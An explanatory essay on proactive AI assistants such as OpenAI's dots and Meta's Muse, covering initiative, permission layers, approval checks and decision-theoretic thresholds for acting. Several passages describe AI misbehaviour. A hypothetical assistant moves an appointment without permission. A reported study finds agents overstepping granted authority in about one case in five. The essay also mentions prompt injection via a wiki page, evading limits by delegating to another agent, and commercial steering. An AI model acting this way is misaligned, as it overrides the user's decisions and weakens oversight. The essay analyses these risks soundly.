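# Proactive AI assistants: who decides, when they step in, and whether their actions can be undone

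## What does it mean for an assistant to act without being asked?

A proactive AI assistant is software that can give reminders, make suggestions or carry out tasks when nobody has told it to. It usually has ongoing access to a person's email, calendar and other accounts, checks them in the background, and sometimes starts a conversation. Several companies now sell such assistants to consumers. OpenAI calls its assistant a "dot". Its December 2026 post, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, lists everyday uses such as spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts.

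Suppose a school emails a parent on Tuesday evening to move a meeting with a teacher to Thursday at four. The parent already has a dental appointment across town at half past three that day, but she doesn't notice the conflict when she reads the email. Her assistant has access to both her inbox and her calendar, so it has the information to detect the conflict, but she has never told it to look for one.

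The assistant can stay silent and check again on Wednesday, when she may well spot the problem herself. It can ask which of the two appointments she would rather keep, or whether it may contact the dentist. It can send her a note that the two overlap and that the dentist has a free slot on Friday at ten, which she can take up or ignore. Or it can cancel the Thursday appointment, book the Friday slot and tell her afterwards.

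*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, preprint, September 2026), a survey of the research, names these four choices silent, ask, assist and act. In this scheme, a silent system does nothing visible for now but can keep observing. Asking means seeking a goal, evidence, a preference or permission that the system lacks. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation.

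Tang and colleagues warn against ranking three of the four options, asking, suggesting and acting, from timid to bold. A question takes up attention. A suggestion leaves the decision with the person but still shapes it. The parent who reads "Friday at ten" may never think of moving the school meeting instead. Acting might spare her the whole task, but it also raises problems of permission and repair that a question would not.

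Real episodes tend to combine these choices. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse agent is getting closer* describes pre-release screenshots of Muse, Meta's personal agent. In them, the agent finds a permission slip for a school trip in the user's email and fills it out. It then finds that the trip needs a chaperone, checks that the user is free that day, and asks whether to sign them up and send a confirmation. Filling out the slip counts as assisting because the slip is still a draft. The question about chaperoning counts as asking, and sending the confirmation email once the user agrees counts as acting.

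*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, distinguishes three kinds of silence that look the same from outside: monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. Ferreira calls the choice of whether to act now, when to act and in what mode the "activation problem". In the paper's example, an assistant picks up three things almost at once: a serious warning about a system at its user's workplace, a run of family messages about something at school, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning goes first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the messages can come later. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first. An assistant that interrupted three times, or led with the wrong item, would fail even if it had detected everything correctly.

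### A test for initiative

Proactive initiative is a system's own choice to remind, suggest or act at a moment, or on a matter, that no current instruction or preset rule has fixed. Tang and colleagues turn this idea into a test with four conditions:

- The system itself introduces something that the instruction or rule did not entail. This can be an opportunity to help, the moment of stepping in, a subgoal, a search for information, or a commitment to some action in the outside world.
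- It had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the task as given.
- It selected its action from an estimate of what the user wants, what the situation is and what would follow.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or one that belongs to a shared task.

The parent's assistant acts without being asked if it writes to her about Thursday because it estimates that she has missed the clash and would want to know. Nobody had raised the matter, and the assistant could have said nothing. Choosing the wording, search route or technical details of a job that someone has already requested does not count as acting without being asked.

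The test is most useful where intuition is unsure. A kitchen timer goes off without anyone prompting it at that moment, but it shows no initiative, because the cook set the time in advance. Ferreira draws the line in much the same place and classes behaviour that a schedule or an event sets off as reactive, however elaborate the steps that follow. The same reasoning applies to a calendar program with a rule that flags every pair of overlapping entries. Yet the parent could receive word for word the same alert from that program as from a proactive assistant. The program follows a fixed rule, while the assistant judges that this overlap is worth raising now. She can't see that difference from the alert, so applying the test takes some knowledge of how the system works inside.

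A scheduled morning summary works much like a timer, because the user chooses both the job and the hour. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a task that checks a set of dashboards each morning and sends a summary of what changed. The system decides how to word the summary, but that is part of carrying out the job. It takes the initiative when it adds something the job didn't include. If the parent asked only for a list of today's appointments, and the system added a remark about Thursday and proposed a new slot, it would be acting on its own initiative even though she chose when the list arrives. Dots do both kinds of work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* distinguishes their scheduled checks, such as a calendar review every morning, from "proactive research", in which a dot looks through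 connected sources before anyone has made a request. Updates from both arrive in the same conversation.

Tang and colleagues count a clarifying question as proactive when asking changes what the system decides next and no protocol requires it. Suppose the parent tells the assistant to move the dentist appointment. If the clinic's rules require the assistant to confirm a date with the patient before any change, the question follows from the protocol and is not proactive. If the assistant could have booked Friday on a decent guess, but asks because a wrong guess would be a nuisance to her, the question is proactive even though she spoke first.

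A fire alarm falls outside the definition, even though it is unrequested, urgent and plainly for the benefit of the people in the building. Tang and colleagues exclude any escalation that a protocol makes compulsory, because silence is not a real option at that moment, and the same reasoning applies to the alarm. A home system that weighs whether smoke from a frying pan justifies waking someone upstairs would not be excluded for this reason, since it could also let them sleep.

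Health apps are a mixed case. In a just-in-time adaptive intervention, the designers set in advance when the app may step in and what it may offer, such as a nudge to take a walk. Tang and colleagues count such a program as proactive when it uses the person's circumstances to decide whether to step in.

The vaguest part of the test is the word "entail". It is clear enough when someone asks for a timer, but much less clear for the large goals that newer assistants invite people to hand over. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a person can share a goal with the agent, which then helps to draw up a plan and "advances the work on its own". If the goal is to save for a car, a proposal to cancel a streaming subscription could be seen as following from the instruction or as something the system introduced. The more natural reading is that a broad goal entails few specific actions, so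 much of what an assistant does under it is initiative, but two careful people could classify the same proposal differently.

The condition about benefit also causes problems, because a message can serve both the user and the company. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) reports that Instinct, a start-up's personal assistant, messages people from the start to tell them what it can do for them. This helps newcomers who don't know where to begin, and it also helps the company keep them as customers.

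Many authors use "proactive" more loosely than this. In their research workshop proposal, *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that simple reminders and recommendation systems are often called proactive, although they work quite differently from systems that anticipate what a person is trying to do. They contrast this usage with organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, directed at the future, and meant to improve a situation or prevent a problem. Under that definition, an employee who only passes on a message at a set time is not being proactive.

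This looseness affects what readers can conclude from the evidence. An experiment with preset alerts can show how an interruption affects a person's concentration, since that person may not know or care what triggered it, but it can't show whether a system is good at choosing when to interrupt.

### Initiative without autonomy, and the reverse

Initiative concerns who starts a task, while autonomy is how far a system works without the user's involvement once the task is under way. The two are easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other.

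The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 had autonomy but hardly any initiative. A user could tell it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, and it would work through websites on its own computer for a long stretch without supervision, but the user picked the task and the moment. Under the test, choosing tools for a job the user has already set is a detail of execution, so it doesn't count as proactive, although OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the system as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills".

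The opposite case is an assistant that tells the parent about the clash and then does nothing until she replies. It raised the matter itself but has almost no autonomy. The proactive research that dots do is close to this pattern, since OpenAI limits it to reading permitted sources and saving private notes.

Most of the products combine acting on instruction with acting on their own initiative. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts an example from the launch. A tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, and the tester's dot noticed, prepared an invoice, and sent it once the tester had approved. The dot acted on its own initiative when it detected the missing bill and drafted one. Sending the invoice was the only step that changed anything in the outside world, and by then it was an instructed act. An approval request like this, in which the assistant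 pauses to ask the user to confirm one specific action, gives the user control of the final step, but the assistant still initiated the work.

An assistant also doesn't need to be powerful to take initiative. Tang and colleagues note that long-term memory, continuous sensing, complex planning and tool use can all improve a proactive assistant, but they aren't what makes it proactive. An assistant may need no memory to warn someone about an immediate hazard, and one that searches years of records only when instructed is still reactive.

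### From the paper clip to the personal agent

By 1990, researchers were writing about "mixed-initiative" interaction, in which either the person or the system may take the lead and pass it back. Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as an animated paper clip, came with Office 97 and offered help with a letter when the user typed something that looked like the start of one. Google Now, launched on Android phones in 2012, showed cards about commute traffic or a delayed flight before the owner had searched for either. Smart speakers later made unprompted suggestions aloud. When a user said "good night", for example, Amazon's Alexa could mention that a light was still on and offer to turn it off. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse. Its product lead, Adam Fry, told Platformer that it worked in the background and gathered the results into a daily set of updates, on subjects from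 Halloween costumes to fish dishes on the menu of a restaurant where the user was due to eat. A group of personal agents followed in autumn 2026. Muse and dots both arrived in September, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* lists Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot among the rivals.

Companies say they are making assistants proactive because many people don't know what to ask for. Fidji Simo, then running OpenAI's applications business, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chat still requires users to give specific instructions and understand what the system can do. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) also calls this one of the biggest roadblocks for new users, but cautions that not everyone will want a chatbot that speaks up unprompted. Siegler, who has tested both Muse and dots and likes them, goes further and believes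 proactive contact will make assistants succeed this time, provided that they don't annoy people into turning them off.

That is partly true, but speaking first can't be all that is new, because the paper clip did it in the 1990s. The larger change is in what an assistant can do after it speaks. The paper clip could offer help with a letter, while an agent with access to someone's mailbox, calendar and means of payment can also write the letter, send it and pay any bill that comes in reply. The fourth choice, acting, now covers a good part of a person's affairs.

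Suppose the assistant took that fourth choice with the parent's dentist appointment. On Wednesday morning, halfway through a meeting, she gets a message that her Thursday appointment is now on Friday. She connected her calendar to the assistant months ago, but it is unclear whether that gave it permission to cancel appointments. The message could have come the evening before, when she was at home with time to object. The clinic may already have given her Thursday slot to another patient, and it may charge for late cancellations. Friday may also be the one day she cannot leave work, which her calendar didn't show. She now needs to know who allowed the change, why it happened when it did, whether it can be undone, and who is responsible for it.

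## Who decides what an assistant may do unasked?

The parent never told her assistant whether it could move a dental appointment, but several people had already made choices that affected what it did on Wednesday morning. The company that built the assistant chose what it can do, its default settings, and which actions must wait for her approval. If she uses it through her job, an administrator at her employer chose whether to make it available and with which tools. She connected her calendar and may have written rules about what the assistant should leave alone. Everything else was left to the model, which judged that moving the appointment was a good idea.

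Some of these choices are limits, which hold whatever the user wants, and others are defaults, which apply until someone with the authority to change them does. Many people never change their settings, so defaults often become permanent. An assistant that can never send email and one that asks before sending may look the same for months, until the user writes "stop asking me about these" and only the second can start sending without asking.

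OpenAI ranks such choices in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the order: OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within what remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the latest version with the one before, notes that only the Spec itself can contain "root-level" instructions, the highest kind. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle. A guideline is weaker still, and can give way to context without anyone mentioning it.

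People who write to the user have no authority in this order. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should by default ignore instructions it finds in a web page or document. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, and the page includes instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask, since someone may have tampered with the page. Similarly, the parent's assistant can learn from the school's email that the meeting has moved, but a line in that email saying "please cancel any conflicting appointments" would not give it permission to cancel them.

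### What a dot may do on its own

OpenAI limits dots most firmly when they act unasked. During proactive research, a dot's research tools "cannot directly" message other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer, according to Search Engine Journal's report on the company's help pages. Users can make a dot's independent actions more or less flexible through settings called Custom Rules, but neither those settings nor the dot itself can lift the restrictions on research.

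The word "directly" leaves room for a dot to act later on what it finds. A dot that discovers the parent's clash overnight can't cancel the appointment with its research tools. If it then acts on the clash, that step falls under OpenAI's ordinary action rules and safety checks, and Custom Rules do affect it. So the read-only limit doesn't by itself guarantee that the parent will hear about the clash before the dot acts on it. For that, she depends on the approval requests.

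Buying has the clearest approval rule. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the dot gathers the items to buy and the user approves each purchase through a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. By December, OpenAI had extended Wallet to American Plus subscribers. According to its announcement that month, a dot also needs approval before it fills in a saved login. In OpenAI's example of a television that has dropped in price, the dot starts the refund request only after the user agrees.

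The fingerprint check applies only to Wallet purchases, however. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has already saved on merchants' websites, and therefore recommends a single rule for all spending. OpenAI may also loosen the rule for Wallet. ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that OpenAI has indicated users could later delegate purchases within set bounds, such as a spending limit, a product category or a period of time. This would replace approval of each purchase with a standing permission, a rule that lets the assistant take a whole class of actions without asking each time.

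The user's own layer starts with the apps she connects, and she may have connected them before dots existed. Dots share plugin permissions with ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Someone who linked her calendar in the spring to ask ChatGPT about her week has therefore also given access to a dot she sets up in the autumn. She agreed to let software read her calendar to answer her questions, but the dot also reads it when she hasn't asked anything, and she may not think of the two as the same permission.

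She can add rules in plain words, and the examples in Tom's Guide show how much a cautious user might want to spell out. Under those rules, a dot may draft emails but must get approval for the exact wording and recipients, a budget sets a spending limit but doesn't authorise a purchase, and a single request for a dinner recipe is no reason to start monitoring what someone eats. Tom's Guide also cautions that telling a dot to keep something private doesn't restrict its access. An instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it, whereas a dot can't read anything new from an app that has been disconnected.

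Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what the dot has already saved from it. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories. They could clear them only with a full reset, which also deleted the dot's conversations and scheduled tasks. Users who pause the dot may also need to separately stop its scheduled tasks and any work it has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex.

At work, an administrator chooses before the employee does. When OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, they were off by default for Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare organisations. In December, OpenAI turned them on by default for Enterprise workspaces, so employees there could get dots even if an administrator had never opened the settings page. It also made dots free for those workspaces to try until 13 January 2027. Administrators can still disable a dot's cloud browser, network access or cloud computer individually.

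OpenAI also wrote in December that a dot had become less likely to request "permission you've already given", but would still check before "important actions". Both phrases leave much to judgement. If the parent approved a change of appointment in October, that may or may not count as permission for the one in December. She might also consider a dental appointment important when the system doesn't classify it that way. Custom Rules let her settle such cases in advance, but only if she anticipates them.

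### Muse and its second agent

Meta's Muse, released on 8 September 2026, has a similar structure. For a service such as email, users choose whether Muse can only read their messages or can also send them on their behalf. Even with permission to send, Muse asks before taking "sensitive" actions, and Meta gives emails and purchases as examples. Muse also shows a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do. The plans are more useful for unrequested actions, because a user who sees them in time can object before Muse carries them out.

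Meta puts the most emphasis on a separate program called the Sentinel. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud, and the Sentinel runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet until the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the person for permission when it needs to. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a comparable separate check before dots act.

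A second checker is useful because an agent in the middle of a task is badly placed to judge whether it should continue. It may have misread the user, or a malicious web page may have misled it, and its own review could repeat the mistake. A separate program can block the action even when the first agent is confident. But being separate doesn't ensure that the checker blocks the right actions. If the Sentinel treats changing an appointment as routine, the person finds out about the change afterwards.

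So it matters who decides that an action is routine. Meta gives two examples of sensitive actions but no general definition, which leaves the classification to Meta and the Sentinel it built. Both examples describe what the agent does and include little about the consequences. Suppose the parent used Muse. She would lose the same clinic slot whether Muse canceled by email or through an online form. Muse would have to ask her before sending the email, but it might not have to ask before submitting the form, because it can fill out forms and Meta doesn't mention them among the actions that need approval.

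Tom's Guide, writing from the user's side, says a dot should ask before deleting files, cancelling services, changing reservations, rescheduling appointments, submitting forms or modifying account settings. This list suggests that a careful person would count more actions as serious than emails and purchases, the two examples companies usually give, and would sort them by how hard they are to undo. It is unclear whether dots or Muse would do any of these things without asking, because both companies describe their checks only in outline.

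A provider does have good reasons to set the initial rules for what an assistant may do unasked. It sees problems across millions of accounts that no single user could anticipate, and few people would finish a questionnaire about forty types of action before using a new app. But a provider can only classify actions in general, and how much an action matters often depends on the person. Moving a dental check-up is trivial for someone who works flexible hours, but the parent, who can't leave work on Fridays, would lose the appointment. It would be sensible for the provider to write the starting list, show it to the user in full, and let her reclassify items. Custom Rules go some way towards this, but a user has to know what a dot treats as unimportant before she can disagree.

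### What the companies ask of their models

Within all these limits, the model still has to judge many cases for itself. OpenAI reissued the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec describes an aim, since OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully match it, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

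The Spec warns against following instructions only to the letter, which makes a model least useful in cases nobody foresaw, and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may raise things unasked, and it should check with the user if it sees an opportunity she might want or expects that she would regret her request on reflection. Someone about to send an angry email, for example, might be glad of a moment to reconsider. But the model shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". The assistant may have been right that the parent would give up the dental appointment before the school meeting, but under the Spec this would have justified only a suggestion.

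Several of the Spec's examples concern the scope of a permission. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose definite terms, such as a budget of at most $4,000 and twenty-four hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user asks the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means possible, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. Even such a broad instruction doesn't allow the model to lie to a third party, so it may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay the fee.

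In a third example, a user tells the model to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it costs less than $20. The model can see an old order confirmation in which the same user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. In the recommended answer, it finds a restaurant and then asks whether to add a note about the allergy. The Spec rejects ordering without mentioning the allergy, and it also rejects adding the note silently, because the user never shared that information for this purpose. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor example, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. He also complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pad thai example still shows that even after a user has said "put in the order", the model may ask a question first if it knows of a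 danger she seems to have overlooked.

The revision also changed the rule on side effects, which are consequences of an action beyond the one the user wanted, such as a late cancellation fee. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects as one way to reduce the damage from a model's errors. The new version changes "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level rule to a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Formally, users can now waive a protection that they previously could not. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Under a separate rule that stays at root level, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a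 test.

It is reasonable to let the user decide which side effects are acceptable, because many of them are hers to accept. If the parent would happily pay a late fee to be free on Thursday, nobody else has much reason to object. But other side effects fall on people who haven't agreed to them, like the colleague whose meeting moves, and the user can't consent on their behalf. The Spec's other rules, including its general instruction to minimise harm, have to protect those people.

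The model also may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or carrying it out indirectly. This rule matters especially for agents that pass work to other agents. Without it, a dot could avoid a limit by handing the job to a system with fewer limits.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two documents are fairly close on initiative. The version of the constitution published in January 2026 includes staying within the scope of a task, and the authority given for it, among the habits of a conscientious professional. Anthropic acknowledges there that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and encourages the model to find ways to ask its question while it continues other work, or to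 make choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic also asks for particular caution just before a destructive step, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay. This approach leaves more to the model's judgement than a fixed list of actions would. It works better for cases that aren't on any list, but makes it harder for users to predict when the model will stop and ask.

### Can past acceptance count as permission?

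Suppose the parent's assistant has proposed four changes to her appointments since September, and she has accepted every one. It then makes a fifth without asking. Whether it had her permission is the most disputed question about standing permissions, and it matters in practice because OpenAI has promised that dots will ask less often.

One reason to count past acceptance is that if people must confirm every small step, the assistant may save them no work, and they may begin to approve requests without reading them. They also cannot write rules for everything in advance, since many preferences only become clear when a case comes up. A good human secretary learns these preferences from experience and would seem obtuse if she kept asking the same question. The Model Spec allows a good deal of this learning. For example, when a user wants to compare job offers, the model can apply priorities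 that he mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets him correct it.

That example concerns advice, however. If the model wrongly assumes that someone cares about predictable hours, they can see the assumption in the answer and correct it before anything is done. But when an assistant wrongly assumes that it may move an appointment, the correction comes after the appointment has been moved. Evidence about what a person likes can improve a suggestion without giving the assistant permission to act, and the Spec's sentence about predictions and decisions seems to rest on the same distinction.

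Another objection is that the parent's four acceptances don't show how much she agreed to. She may have agreed to appointment changes in general, only to those four, or only to changes on days when she works from home. She would set the scope of a rule she wrote herself, but the assistant sets the scope of one it infers from her behaviour, and she may not learn what that scope is until something goes wrong. Tom's Guide's suggested rules avoid this problem by stating that approval of one message doesn't give permission to send future ones.

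Even a high rate of correct guesses may not be good enough. An assistant that correctly predicts its user's answer 95 per cent of the time, and acts unasked on those predictions twenty times a week, will do something unwanted about once a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on the action. Few people would mind a misfiled newsletter every week, but most would switch off an assistant that wrongly cancelled an appointment that often.

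People who want stricter rules say that a permission should be verifiable, that it should expire, and that the user should be able to withdraw it. A permission is verifiable if someone can show when the user granted it and what it covered. Wallet's approvals come close to this for purchases, since each one reportedly leaves a clear record that could help in a dispute. An expiry date guards against old permissions that no longer suit the user's life. Withdrawal is the hardest of the three to provide when an assistant infers permissions. If a dot keeps an inferred permission among its memories, a user who can't view or delete individual memories can't find or cancel it. She can write a new rule that overrides it, but only if she suspects it exists.

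Explicit permission can outlast the circumstances in which it made sense, so the model still has to notice when they change. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but one month the bank details on the invoice are different. The model should stop, even though the payment is within the written rule, because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Models also exceed explicit permissions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a university study in which agents went beyond their granted authority in 19.2 per cent of cases.

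When a user withdraws a permission and later seems to want it back, it can be unclear what the assistant should do. In another of the Spec's examples, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the rule didn't cover them. Mowshowitz would like users to be able to set rules that are harder to cancel in a weak moment, whereas OpenAI has the model follow the more recent instruction. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend for an ordinary assistant, where the larger risk is that users can't get it to do what they now want, but it is less useful to people who set such rules because they don't trust their later selves.

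Neither side would have much reason to reject a compromise in which the assistant infers what permission to propose and the user decides whether to grant it. After the parent accepts a fourth change, the assistant could ask whether, for the next six months, it may move routine dental appointments without checking with her, as long as the new time is free in her calendar and there is no fee. She would have to answer one question, but if she agrees, she would get fewer requests and a permission whose terms she has read, with an end date and a place where she can cancel it.

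### What the provider gains from speaking first

The companies that set these defaults also profit from what assistants do with them. People use an assistant that waits for instructions only when they remember to open it, while one that makes contact brings them back. The start-up Instinct shows that a helpful introduction can also retain customers. Providers still benefit from initiative after the first week. Tasks that a dot starts or manages in Codex or ChatGPT Work count towards the user's plan allowance, and OpenAI says that people will later be able to add more dots and scale up each one's output. More initiative therefore tends to mean more usage, and heavier users have more reason to buy a larger plan. This does not make any particular suggestion bad, but it gives the provider a reason to prefer that a dot speak up a little too often rather than too rarely.

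The conflict is sharper with purchases, because an assistant that proposes a cheaper internet provider, restocks the kitchen or finds a birthday present also chooses which shops the user gets to consider. Engadget reports that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through Wallet for now, but expects it to become a source of revenue eventually. Even if no one pays for recommendations, a dot's suggestions could lean towards OpenAI's partners because some shops are much easier for dots to use than others. Dots can order directly from partners including Walmart, Best Buy, Instacart and DoorDash, while Amazon, Delta and United Airlines have banned purchases by AI agents on their sites. The user might never learn that a site the dot couldn't use had a better offer.

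Meta says that Muse shares neither a person's conversations nor the data on their virtual machine with its advertising systems. This promise matters a lot because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but it doesn't cover what Muse recommends. In one of Meta's own examples of unprompted help, Muse turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The user chose to save the video, but Instagram's ranking system selected it for her, so commercial influence can reach Muse's suggestions even if no data goes back to the advertising systems. Meta also uses people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

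OpenAI's commitments concern the model's conduct. The Spec forbids it to push a paid subscription on free-plan users who say they are short of money and only need coding advice and help with their emails. It also tells the model not to covertly bias answers based on what it knows about a person. The stated goal is that users never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The subscription example also has an obvious answer. A harder case would be a user who could afford the larger plan and would benefit slightly from it, and whose dot has just used up her allowance on research she didn't request.

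The best-documented case of steering by a company that helps people find things predates these assistants. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own comparison-shopping service more prominently in search results than rival services, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case shows that a company's incentive to favor its own services can shape a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that investigators needed years and access to internal data to establish this. It is not evidence that dots or Muse do anything similar.

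Steering by a personal assistant would be harder to detect than steering in search results, where anyone can see who came first. An assistant may name a single shop, at a time it chooses, and give every user a different answer. Outsiders could still test for steering by setting up matched accounts with identical needs and comparing what the assistant proposes when a partner sells the item with what it proposes when only a non-partner does. They would also need to record when it stays silent, because an assistant can steer people just as well by not mentioning a cheaper option.

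## How can an assistant weigh silence against stepping in?

An assistant with permission to move the parent's dental appointment must still decide whether it should, without knowing whether she has already noticed the clash. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presents a method for making such choices that researchers still build on.

His method begins with the probability, p, that the user has a particular goal, such as arranging a meeting. The designer then puts a value, called a utility, on four outcomes: the system may act when the user wanted it to or when she didn't, and it may do nothing in either case. The expected utility (EU) of acting is the average of the two outcomes in which the system acts, weighted by how likely each one is:

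EU(act) = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of doing nothing is the same sum for the other two outcomes. Doing nothing is better when p is low, acting is better when p is high, and the two are equal at a threshold, p*:

p* = L / (L + B)

Here L is how much worse an unwanted action is than leaving the user alone, and B is how much better a wanted action is than failing to help. If L and B are equal, the system should act once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the user wants the action. If L is three times B, it should be at least 75 per cent sure.

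Horvitz then adds the option of asking. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but if the user wants help, asking first is usually a little worse than helping right away. The system now has two thresholds for p. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

Horvitz's team built this rule into LookOut, an experimental assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit or save. If the probability was lower, it asked whether she wanted help, and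 if it was lower still, it waited.

Several features made wrong guesses less annoying. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the most likely week instead of picking a day. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the probability that the user wanted help was higher, or when it heard the user say "hmmm". Users could also set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

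Acting was a fairly mild step for LookOut because the appointment was a draft until the user saved it. Tang and colleagues would probably call this assisting. Horvitz's rule also works for actions that take effect immediately, but with quite different numbers.

### A worked example

Let p be the probability that the parent needs help with the clash. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

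| Choice | She needs no help | She needs help | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Ask | −2 | 6 | −2 + 8p |
| Act | −12 | 10 | −12 + 22p |

Silence does no harm if she is already handling the matter, but it does 10 units of harm if she misses the appointment. A needless question does 2 units, and moving an appointment she wanted to keep does 12.

If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that she needs help, silence is worth −5, asking 2 and acting −1, so it should ask. Silence is best when the probability that she needs help is below 0.11, asking is best between 0.11 and 0.71, and acting is best above 0.71.

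If she is in a meeting, asking is worth 2 less than before, or −4 + 8p, while the value of acting stays the same. The two thresholds become 0.22 and 0.57. The assistant now stays silent up to a higher probability, which makes sense when she is busy, but it also starts acting at a lower one. When she is free, it would ask her at p = 0.6, but when she is in a meeting, it would move the appointment without asking.

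This gets worse as the penalty for asking rises. In this example, if the penalty for a needless question exceeds 6.75, and the value of a useful one falls correspondingly, asking is never the best choice. The assistant then switches directly from staying silent to acting at p = 0.375, when she probably doesn't need help.

Horvitz also considers a busy user, but he expects the threshold for acting to rise when she is deep in other work, because an unwanted action is then more distracting. That was reasonable for LookOut, which acted by opening a window on her screen. If her being busy lowers the value of acting and asking by 2 each, the upper threshold stays at 0.71. But an agent that changes an appointment in the background doesn't disturb her at that moment, so only the value of asking falls. The perverse result is therefore a bigger problem for today's agents than it was for LookOut.

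In a third version, the action is irreversible because the clinic would immediately give her Thursday slot to someone else. The penalty for an unwanted change is now 30 instead of 12, so acting is worth −30 + 40p. With the penalty for asking a question back at its original value, the assistant should act only when p is above 0.875.

### Why permission is a limit and not a cost

A developer could try to stop the assistant from acting during the meeting by adding a penalty for acting without permission. With a penalty of 3, acting is worth −15 + 22p, and the threshold for acting while she is busy rises from 0.57 to 0.79. So an assistant that was 80 per cent sure would still move the appointment without permission. A larger penalty would prevent this here, but the developer would need to know in advance how large a benefit the penalty might have to outweigh.

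Tang and colleagues therefore remove forbidden actions before the assistant compares its options. Their model keeps a record of what the user has authorised, including the purpose and an expiry date. If the record doesn't cover an action, the assistant can't choose it, however useful it looks. The record always permits silence, and the assistant may still ask for permission. In the example, an assistant that isn't allowed to move appointments can only stay silent or ask while the parent is in her meeting. It stays silent below 0.22 and asks above it, even if it is almost certain she would agree.

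A second limit is meant to prevent severe harm. The assistant may not take an action if the probability of a loss above a fixed size is greater than a small tolerance, such as one in a hundred. This limit is separate because a severe loss can be so unlikely that it barely changes the average.

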